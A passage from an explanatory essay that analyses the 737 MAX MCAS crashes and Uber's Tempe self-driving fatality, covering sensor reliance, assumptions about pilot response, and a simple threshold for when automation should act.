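| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not given |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

Over these four rounds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for only 10. The first officer also pulled on the control column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds. Regulations let a design require no more than 75 pounds, and only briefly. By then, pulling could no longer make up for the position of the stabilizer.

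The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cutout switches, which would have disabled all electric movement of the stabilizer and left them to turn it with a hand wheel. But they had to recognize the problem first. The procedure for using the switches described a stabilizer that moved continuously, while this one stopped and started, and neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. On earlier 737s, pilots could also interrupt a nose-down command by pulling back on the column, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, but Boeing had disabled that response while MCAS was active.

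### How an assumption about pilots justified one sensor

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within three seconds. It therefore rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, and this rating determined whether one sensor was enough. The probability limit is one in 100,000 for a "major" failure and one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one. Investigators roughly estimated that a sensor on the MAX failed once in a million flight hours, which would meet the first limit but exceed the second by a factor of ten. They based this estimate on a single failure, so the true rate could be quite different.

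In the accident, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation but did not use electric trim until MCAS had acted for ten seconds. This was an understandable response from someone who didn't know why the column was heavy. Test pilots had shown that the aircraft met the requirements, but they knew far more about its design than an airline crew would.

During development, flight tests had also led Boeing to increase how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so MCAS could reach the end of that range in two uncorrected activations instead of seven. Limiting each activation offers little protection unless the total effect is also limited, and Boeing's analysis did not adequately consider repeated activations.

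### The second MAX crash and a disputed explanation

On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a sensor gave a false reading.

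The NTSB agreed that false readings had triggered MCAS but disputed other parts of the Ethiopian report. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. It also called the report's finding about missing documentation misleading, because four months before the crash Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline with a MAX.

The claim that pilots had not been told about MCAS therefore fits the Lion Air crash much better than the Ethiopian one. Sending a document to an airline doesn't ensure that its pilots can recognize a failure amid several alarms, but the second crash suggests that basic information may not be enough. The official report offers limited help in explaining why. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticized it for neglecting how the crew behaved and what influenced them.

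### How much authority the sensing justified

Uber weakened its car's emergency response to avoid needless interventions and relied on a person to compensate. Boeing let MCAS push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor and relied on pilots to counteract its mistakes. Giving the machine more authority would probably have helped in Tempe, but MCAS already had too much on the Lion Air flight.

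A simple calculation explains why the same answer doesn't suit both. Let p be the probability that a detected danger is real, H the harm from failing to act on a real danger, and F the harm from acting on a false one. The machine should act when

p > F/(F + H)

If hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 100 and a needless stop carries a penalty of 1, the car should brake whenever the danger is more than about 1 percent likely to be real. A nose-down command from MCAS close to the ground can be as deadly as the stall it should prevent. If the penalties are equal, MCAS should act only when the danger is more likely real than not. Two sensors that disagree by 21 degrees can't establish that without other evidence, because either could be faulty. If MCAS had compared them, the disagreement would have been a good reason to do nothing.

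The penalties in this example are invented, and frequent false braking could make F much larger on a busy road. The calculation also leaves out the operator, whom both companies treated as a dependable safeguard. In Tempe, long periods with nothing to do made it easy for the operator to stop watching. On the Lion Air flight, the crew was working hard, but one faulty sensor set off so many warnings that they obscured the fault's most dangerous effect. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on US fighters reverses the roles in the Uber car. A person flies and a machine is the backup, so boredom during long waits doesn't weaken the monitoring.

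### The flight before the crash

Investigators can reconstruct accidents in such detail partly because a crash makes people look for the records. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. That crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, then completed the flight safely.

The captain of that flight knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor and asked an off-duty crew on board to help. Either advantage might explain why this crew succeeded and the next one did not, but two flights are too few to tell.

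After landing, the crew reported some of the faults but did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had used the cutout switches. The airline did not treat the flight as a serious incident, the engineers in Jakarta lacked the information they needed to find the bad sensor, and the next morning's crew had no warning. If that crew's flight had not crashed, few people would have learned how close the earlier flight had come to crashing.

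Most cases of successful reliance leave even fewer records. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the accident report contains a detailed record of one operator's gaze on one trip. To find out whether looking away makes a crash more likely, investigators also need to know how often operators look away when nothing happens. Suppose operators are distracted in nine out of ten crashes. If they are distracted for 34 percent of all driving, the risk of a crash is about 17 times as high when they are distracted as when they are attentive. If the figure is 85 percent, the risk is only about 1.6 times as high.

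Even that comparison would not show how often operators' trust is well placed. An operator who glances away on an empty, well-mapped road may be trusting the car appropriately, but the same glance near a pedestrian could be fatal. Uber's inward- and forward-facing cameras could have recorded both the glance and the road. By reviewing randomly chosen minutes of footage from uneventful trips, the company could have checked whether its operators watched more closely where the software was weakest.
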